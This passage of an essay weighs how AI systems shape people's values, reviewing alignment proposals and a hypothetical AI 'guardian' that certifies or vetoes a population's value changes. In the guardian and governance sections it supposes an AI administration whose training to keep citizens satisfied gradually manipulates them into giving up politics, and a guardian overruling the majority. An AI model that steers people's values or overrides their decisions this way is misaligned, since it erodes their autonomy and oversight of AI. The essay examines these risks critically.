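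Knowing people's reasons would help, but Benson's student and the hungry wife can both give reasons that they learned from an oppressive norm. The study also raises a practical problem for anyone who wants to limit an AI system's influence. Measuring that influence requires knowing how much people would have changed without the system, and much of the apparent change may be noise. Two weeks is also too short to reveal much about slow changes in values.

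### Which changes should count?

Three proposals try to avoid the choice between the original Bob and the converted one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences vary too much with time and context to be the target for a general assistant. It proposes that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those norms negotiate and agree on them. A good assistant might tell Alice plainly what fast food is doing to her health and leave the decision to her, but it would not quietly talk her out of caring, even if she might later be grateful.

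On this view, influence is legitimate if it respects norms that the people affected have agreed on. This handles Alice's case well, but it relies heavily on the agreement. In the hungry wife's village, everybody might agree that a good assistant reminds wives to serve the men first. If the men's power produced that agreement, Williams would say the agreement doesn't justify the norm, so we would still need to examine the villagers' preferences, this time about assistants.

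Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and try to govern how they do it. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and propose five limits:

- The system should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should not reject the outcome when looking back at the end.
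- Preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone without the system, or too fast.
- Factual beliefs that affect preferences should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The second limit alone would not protect Bob, because it relies on his views after he has been converted. The fourth probably would, since conspiracy theories are usually false. But the limits can also count against changes that many people would welcome. If an assistant leads the hungry wife to question why men eat first, she may be torn for months between the rule and her own hunger, and under the first limit that conflict counts against the change.

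The third limit is stricter than it looks. Kanwal and Tran add up the gaps at each moment between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it, and the total must stay within a budget. Suppose the wife moves 3 points from her old view and stays there. She uses up 3 points every week and exceeds a budget of 30 in the eleventh week, although she stopped changing long before. A passing enthusiasm would use up far less of the budget than a lasting change of mind.

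Comparing people with how they would have developed without the system also assumes that this development would have been acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that it may not be acceptable when existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that protecting people's agency may then require intervention. They let the comparison vary with the setting, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. But someone still has to choose the comparison for the hungry wife, and an outsider who thinks she was wronged will choose a different one than her husband would.

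Rachel Freedman worries more about systems that resist change. If the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had created AI and aligned it with their own values, and it had become as widely used as chatbots are today, it would have held later generations to the moral views of the 1950s. Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep a system up to date than retraining it. Developers first use many people's choices to learn a small set of shared scoring functions, then represent each person as a list of weights on those functions. A jury of these simulated people votes on the AI system's possible answers. When values shift, developers ask new people a few questions to work out their weights, then add them to the jury.

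In one version, the jury includes only people recruited in the last ω rounds of questions. If the population's values move by at most δ per round, the jury's values lag behind the population's by at most (ω − 1)δ/2 on average. With five rounds and a δ of 0.1, that is 0.2, because the average juror is two rounds out of date. Dropping jurors sooner reduces the lag but leaves a smaller jury, which may represent the population less well.

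Freedman tested the method on invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set their typical values by hand, giving most sixteenth-century jurors a negative weight on equality and most twenty-first-century jurors a strongly positive one, so the test shows how the voting works but isn't evidence of how morality changed. On a question about gender equality, each century's jury chose a different answer. A mixed jury chose the sixteenth-century answer under two voting rules and the twentieth-century answer under two others. This suggests that when a population is divided, whoever picks the voting rule may decide whose values win.

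This method follows any change in the population's values, so it would follow the effects of a successful propaganda campaign as closely as it would have followed the growing belief in women's equality. If the AI system itself had turned most people into conspiracy theorists, the new jurors would vote for more conspiracy theories. To prevent that, someone would need the authority to reject a value shift that most people sincerely endorse.

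## What would an AI guardian be doing if it rejected a value change that people endorse?

A guardian is a person, court or AI system with the power to accept or reject a population's revision of its values. Courts have a little of this power when they strike down popular laws. In a hypothetical country, the founders don't want to force their own values on their descendants, but fear that propaganda or persuasive machines could corrupt their descendants' values. So they fix only the procedure for revising values. Citizens can propose any revision and vote on it, but it takes effect only if an AI guardian certifies that the change in people's values is authentic.

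The arrangement is hypothetical, but researchers have examined parts of it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could let a society keep its values fixed for millions of years. Computers can copy information and correct errors in the copies, so a detailed statement of what the society wants could survive unchanged, and AI systems could keep enforcing it. A procedure for revising values is more flexible than a fixed list, but if the guardian's definition of "authentic" never changes, the founders have still permanently decided what counts as authentic.

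Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, especially whether the person directs it and can stop it. If a man who finds jazz boring suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he loves it, the change is legitimate. It is illegitimate if a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make a woman love jazz just as much. The change falls somewhere in between if someone watches whatever a recommendation system offers, gets a lot of jazz videos and becomes obsessed. Most shifts in a whole population's values probably resemble this last case, since nobody forces them and hardly anyone seeks them.

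### What people would want if they knew more

A guardian might try to settle such cases by asking what people would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), starts with a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should extend this idea to humanity's wishes. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

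Yudkowsky wanted such a system to require more support to approve a change than to block one. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. He also wanted the system to consider how strong and clear preferences were, as well as how many people held them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

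Although this seems to favour a guardian with a veto, Yudkowsky decided while writing the essay that these cautious rules might not belong in the system's starting design, because they could make it too hard to move beyond the programmers' first attempt. He also held that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should drop the matter, because people are bad at working out what their friends would want and too keen to run each other's lives. He thought different precautions apply to AI, so a guardian that overrules Fred has to be much better than people at working out what he would want.

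The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a problem that greater intelligence may not solve. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should we imagine the wiser version of an altruist as having read it? She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Asking her wiser self wouldn't settle the question, because we would first have to choose whether that self had read the novel. Approval from people whom a method has changed is also weak support for the method, because they will usually be glad of the change.

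A guardian that simulates wiser citizens would face this problem whenever the order of their experiences affects their conclusions. A simulated citizen might insist on keeping elections if she studied the history of dictatorships before living through another decade of good government, but might not if she studied it afterwards. Yudkowsky suggests leaving options open when the results diverge, and not guessing when they become too chaotic. But under this country's procedure, a change needs the guardian's certification, so if the guardian declines to guess, the old values stay in place.

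### A vote to give up politics

Suppose AI systems have run a country's hospitals, taxes, schools and transport well for forty years. Citizens still vote six times a year, but the results rarely change much. In a secret ballot, 80% now vote to hand nearly all political decisions to the AI administration and keep one national vote every ten years. Nobody has lied to them or threatened them. Most supporters say politics is tedious and they have better things to do.

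The answer depends on the test that the founders wrote into the procedure:

| Test | What matters in this case | Would the guardian certify the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Supporters approve of it without mixed feelings | Yes |
| Elster's freedom condition | They were free to take part in politics and knew it | Yes |
| Ammann | Nobody forced the change, but few people deliberately directed it | Unclear |
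| Yudkowsky | A mild wish of 80% conflicts with a strong wish of 20% | Perhaps not |
| Terlazzo | Older supporters remember politics that mattered, and younger ones don't | Yes for the old, no for the young |
| Williams | AI-run schools taught that the administration governs well | No, if that teaching is the only reason people accept its power |
| Enoch | People may have had a right to more real self-government than they got | Yes, unless that injustice shaped their wish |
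| Nussbaum's list | Control over one's political environment is a central capability | No |

Not all of these are strictly tests of authenticity, but founders could use any of them as the guardian's standard. The guardian could know everything about the citizens and still not know which row to use. Someone who thinks that governing oneself is part of a good life will be drawn to Nussbaum's list, while someone who thinks that politics is only a way to get good government may find Frankfurt's test sufficient. So by choosing a test, the founders partly decided how much political participation matters, a question they had meant to leave to the citizens. If the guardian rejects the vote, it enforces the founders' answer against 80% of the people now alive.

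The AI administration governs in a way that makes people uninterested in governing, and then offers to relieve them of the work. More research might not settle whether the system has distorted what people want because, as in Pettigrew's society of carers, there may be no fact to find.

A better objection to the vote, which doesn't require diagnosing anyone's preferences, is that the new rule would also take political power from the 20% who want to keep it and from children who have not yet decided. People who find politics tedious can already stay at home. The men who voted against women's suffrage in Massachusetts similarly decided for women who wanted the vote. In a related exception to his defence of liberty, Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice.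 The founders could have protected political rights openly in the constitution, and a court could then defend those rights without claiming that the majority didn't really want what it voted for.

A guardian that claims to know the citizens' real wishes is in a stranger position, because it is an AI system judging their vote to leave their decisions to AI systems. Accepting the vote lets the administration take over most of politics, but rejecting it still means that an AI system has overruled the citizens on the largest political question they have faced.

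### Ninety mistakes in 180 vetoes

Even if everyone agreed on a test, the guardian would sometimes misapply it. Suppose that 1,000 value shifts come before it, that 100 of them are inauthentic, and that it judges 90% of each kind correctly:

| | Guardian vetoes | Guardian accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic shifts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Authentic shifts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

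If an AI guardian reviews 1,000 value shifts, 100 of them inauthentic, and judges 90% of each kind correctly, it will issue 180 vetoes. Half of them will be mistakes, because authentic shifts outnumber inauthentic ones by nine to one. If only 10 of the shifts were inauthentic, 99 of its 108 vetoes would be wrong. If 500 were inauthentic, only 50 of its 500 vetoes would be wrong. To judge how far to trust a veto, citizens therefore need to know how common inauthentic shifts are, as well as how accurate the guardian is. For nine out of ten vetoes to be right in the original example, the guardian would have to recognise about 99% of authentic shifts while still catching 90% of inauthentic ones.

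A guardian that accepted every shift would also make 100 mistakes, because it would let through all 100 inauthentic ones. A veto prevents 90 of those mistakes but wrongly blocks 90 authentic shifts, so the country gains nothing in accuracy. The veto is worth having only if accepting an inauthentic shift usually does more harm than blocking an authentic one.

Blocking an authentic change in values can do enormous harm. Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) turned many readers against slavery, largely by making them grieve for invented characters. A guardian with a strict rule against emotional persuasion might have treated their change of view as manipulation and kept slavery legal. Most movements that we now admire also used slogans and social pressure, so a test that judges changes in values by how they came about can easily count against these movements.

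It is also hard to see how anyone could verify that the guardian is right 90% of the time. Doctors can check a screening test with a biopsy, but developers have no equivalent test for authenticity. They would have to compare the guardian's decisions with people's judgements, and people use different criteria. Suppose that two panels of experts apply different criteria to the same 1,000 shifts. Each panel finds 100 inauthentic shifts, but only 60 shifts are on both lists. A guardian that matches the first panel perfectly will, by the second panel's criteria, have issued 40 wrong vetoes and missed 40 shifts that it should have stopped.

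Yudkowsky's general safety rule is roughly to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. This is good advice for a system that predicts the weather, but people who disagree about what authenticity is will also disagree about whether they have seen a guardian work better than they do.

### Values that nobody tested

The citizens' old attachment to politics also had causes. Their great-grandparents may have learned it from civics lessons, patriotic holidays, or a law that fined people for not voting, and no guardian approved those influences. A guardian that examines only changes in values treats the existing ones as authentic simply because they were there first.

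Suppose the old enthusiasm for voting and the new indifference both fail Terlazzo's test, because most people had no live alternative in either period. A guardian that vetoed the change would be protecting one inauthentic value from another. A fairer guardian would test both. If both failed, inauthenticity would be no reason to prefer the old value, and the country would have to choose on other grounds.

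*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which discusses proposals to enhance human intelligence, offers a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we should ask whether they think reducing it would be bad too. If they do, they should give a reason to believe that the present level is about the best possible. LessWrong's *reversal test* applies this to lifespan. People who oppose longer lives should either accept that shorter lives would be better or have strong reasons for thinking that we now live for about the right length of time.

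To apply the reversal test to the vote, suppose citizens wanted to vote sixty times a year. If the guardian thinks that both sixty votes a year and one vote a decade would be worse than six a year, it should explain why six is better. The guardian could reply that it has no view about the best number and objects only to how people came to want a change. This is a fair reply, because the reversal test was designed for judgements about consequences, but the test is easy to adapt. Imagine that forty years of AI-run civics lessons had made 80% of citizens want sixty votes a year, and that the influence on them had been just as strong. If the guardian would certify that change but reject the change to one vote a decade, it is protecting participation, even though its stated reason is authenticity.

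Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify favouring the status quo. They might justify it here because the two changes are not equally easy to undo. Citizens who are tired of voting sixty times a year can cut back the following year, but those who have left politics alone for thirty years may no longer have the parties, newspapers and habits they would need to take power back. This is a good reason to be especially careful about giving up participation, but it concerns the effects of the change and would be just as good if everybody's wish for the change were perfectly authentic.

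Time makes the baseline even harder to establish, because most people will probably come to agree with whatever the guardian decides. Suppose it accepts the vote, and thirty years later 95% of citizens approve of the result. Many of them have never known anything else. Approval of a smoking ban can rise within days of its start, so decades of approval would not be surprising even if the change had been a mistake. If the guardian had rejected the vote, children would have grown up voting six times a year, learned that decent people do so, and mostly approved of that.

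The guardian can't ignore the later generation just because it grew up under the new values, since the present generation grew up under the old ones. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most opponents of slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, starts from what people who now exist would want on reflection, so people born later would have a say only if the present generation, on reflection, would want to give them one.

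The country could learn more by letting the new generation compare the two systems. If a few cities kept the old system of six votes a year, and young people elsewhere could live in one of them for a while, their later approval of the AI administration would mean much more. It would still not be free of influence, but they would be choosing between two systems they knew.

### The guardian's own upbringing

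The guardian's developers may have written down its standard or trained it on examples that people had labelled authentic or inauthentic. Either way, training probably rewarded the guardian for agreeing with them, so if citizens ask it whether the standard is a good one, it will probably say yes.

Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and says it therefore doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. The same caution should apply to a guardian's endorsement of its own values. It would be odd to discount the approval of 80% of citizens because their upbringing explains it, while trusting the judgment of a system whose training explains its own approval.

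That doesn't make the standard wrong. A judge's education explains much of what the judge believes, and the judge may still give excellent reasons for a ruling. But the guardian's confidence adds nothing to its reasons, and citizens need to be able to examine those reasons themselves. Consulting a second guardian adds little if the same company trained both in the same way.

The guardian may have helped cause the shift it is judging. Suppose the same developers built the administration and trained it to keep citizens satisfied. People who don't care about politics complain less about their government, so the training may have favoured anything that made them care less, much as Alice's assistant learns to soothe her until she stops worrying about food. If the guardian is part of that administration, it shouldn't be the only judge of the vote. By certifying the vote, it would approve the results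 of its own influence, and by rejecting it, it would use the effect of AI rule on citizens to justify an AI system overruling them.

Ammann describes a slower kind of influence, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Once a school measures learning by grades, teachers and pupils focus more on grades and less on things like curiosity, and they become worse at noticing what the grades leave out. A written standard of authenticity could affect a country similarly. Campaigners would learn to collect whatever evidence the guardian accepts. Citizens might gradually stop asking questions about their values that the standard doesn't cover, which would make it harder for them to notice if the standard was mistaken.

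### Accepting whatever people endorse

A guardian could avoid most of these difficulties by certifying every change that a majority sincerely endorses. It would need no theory of authenticity, and it would never tell people that they don't know their own minds. But it would do nothing about the danger the founders feared because, like Freedman's simulated jury, it would follow changes caused by propaganda as readily as any others.

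Consent can be manufactured gradually. Suppose that 20% of citizens initially want to give up politics, and that the administration's schools, news services and personal assistants raise the figure by 3 points a year. After twenty years it reaches 80%. The change is never sudden, and all the supporters are sincere. A guardian that counts sincere supporters will certify the result. So will one that investigates only year-on-year jumps of 5 points or more. One that looks back over the full twenty years will see a 60-point shift, but it will still have to work out how much of that the administration caused.

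The certificate could make things worse than having no guardian. Without one, the 20% who lost could say that the administration had manipulated the country, and some people would take the complaint seriously. Once an official guardian has declared the change authentic, the same complaint sounds like sore losing. Anyone who managed to shape public opinion would receive an official finding that they had done nothing wrong.

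A guardian that accepts every endorsed change gives the most power to whoever is best at changing minds, so it isn't neutral. This may not matter much in a country with many newspapers, parties, churches and schools, because they compete. Democracies mostly have no guardian that checks whether voters' values are their own, and they have still corrected some terrible mistakes. But this defence of accepting every endorsement depends on competition, and in the imagined country one administration runs the schools and the news, and perhaps also the assistants that people consult before they vote. The citizens may never hear a good case for the other side from anyone they trust.

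Wrongly accepting a value change is a hard mistake to discover, because the people whose values were manipulated are content. The hungry wife doesn't complain about going short, and citizens who have learned to find politics pointless will not complain about losing it. If a guardian wrongly blocks a change, most of the population knows that it has lost something, and people can protest and try again. A guardian that judged its record by counting complaints would therefore conclude that it should accept more changes.

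Some changes, once accepted, also remove the means of correcting them. Under the proposal in this case, citizens would keep one vote every ten years, so they could in theory change their minds. But if the next proposal abolished that vote too, a majority could approve it just as sincerely, and a guardian that accepts every vote would have no ground for refusing.

Without judging anybody's values, a guardian could check whether people had a free press, schools with different owners and AI assistants from rival developers, and report when one source had come to dominate. This still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much variety is enough. But people who disagree about whether politics matters could more easily agree that one administration should not control everything citizens hear about it.

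### Weaker powers than a veto

A country could give the guardian powers between a veto and automatic approval. Governments already use some of these powers to delay or revisit their own decisions. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. Sweden changes its constitution only after parliament has voted for the change twice, with a general election in between. In Canada, a legislature can override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, after which the override lapses unless renewed.

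These institutions don't show how an AI guardian would perform, but we can use the earlier numbers to compare a few designs. In the third row, a second reviewer checks every veto. The reviewer is also right about 90% of each kind of shift, and its errors are independent of the guardian's. In the last row, the guardian can only delay the shifts it suspects and call a second vote. We assume that 90% of authentic shifts and half of inauthentic ones win the second vote.

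| Guardian's power | Authentic shifts blocked | Inauthentic shifts accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Veto | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Veto, with an independent reviewer who must agree | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Delay, followed by a second vote | 9 | 55 | 64 |

Appeal looks excellent in the table because the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second reviewer is an AI system with the same training as the first, it may repeat all the same errors, which would bring the total back to 100. Human judges would be more independent of the guardian, but they grew up in the same country as the voters. A mixed panel that included people from abroad might do better, although citizens could reasonably ask why foreigners should have a say in their values.

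Delay helps only if inauthentic wishes tend to fade. A year's wait could make a great difference after a month of panic about some crime, but it may make none after forty years of comfort. If every inauthentic shift won the second vote, the last row would show 109 mistakes, which is worse than having no guardian. So the country should put the delay to use, for example by letting several cities make important decisions for themselves and publishing the results. The guardian must also be barred from ordering one delay after another, because that would amount to a veto.

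If the guardian published its reasons, citizens could answer them. It might point out that hardly anyone under sixty has taken part in a vote that changed anything. Citizens could check this, and they could decide that it doesn't matter. But a highly persuasive guardian could use its reasons to push people towards its own view, and then call their agreement authentic. It would be safer to limit the guardian to a short statement of evidence and give the other side equal space to reply.

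Protected dissent matters most to the 20% in the minority. They could keep their own newspapers and associations, with public money if necessary, and perhaps self-governing towns. This protects them whether or not the majority's wish is authentic, and it keeps alternatives available to everyone's children. It works less well when one group's values harm other people. For example, a country that abolishes slavery can't let a few towns keep it just to preserve an alternative.

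A guardian's refusal might lapse after ten years unless the guardian produced new evidence, so that no generation could bind the next one indefinitely. A change that the guardian doubted might also lapse after ten years unless citizens renewed it. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that the starting rules of an AI system should not include steps that later people can't undo.

For the vote, an expiry date alone would probably achieve little. After ten years without politics, people might renew the arrangement out of habit, or because nobody remembered how to run a campaign. The country could bring back the six yearly votes for the final two years, on questions the administration had agreed not to decide, and hold the renewal vote at the end. Some citizens would resent the extra work, but those who chose to give up politics again would have had some recent practice at it.
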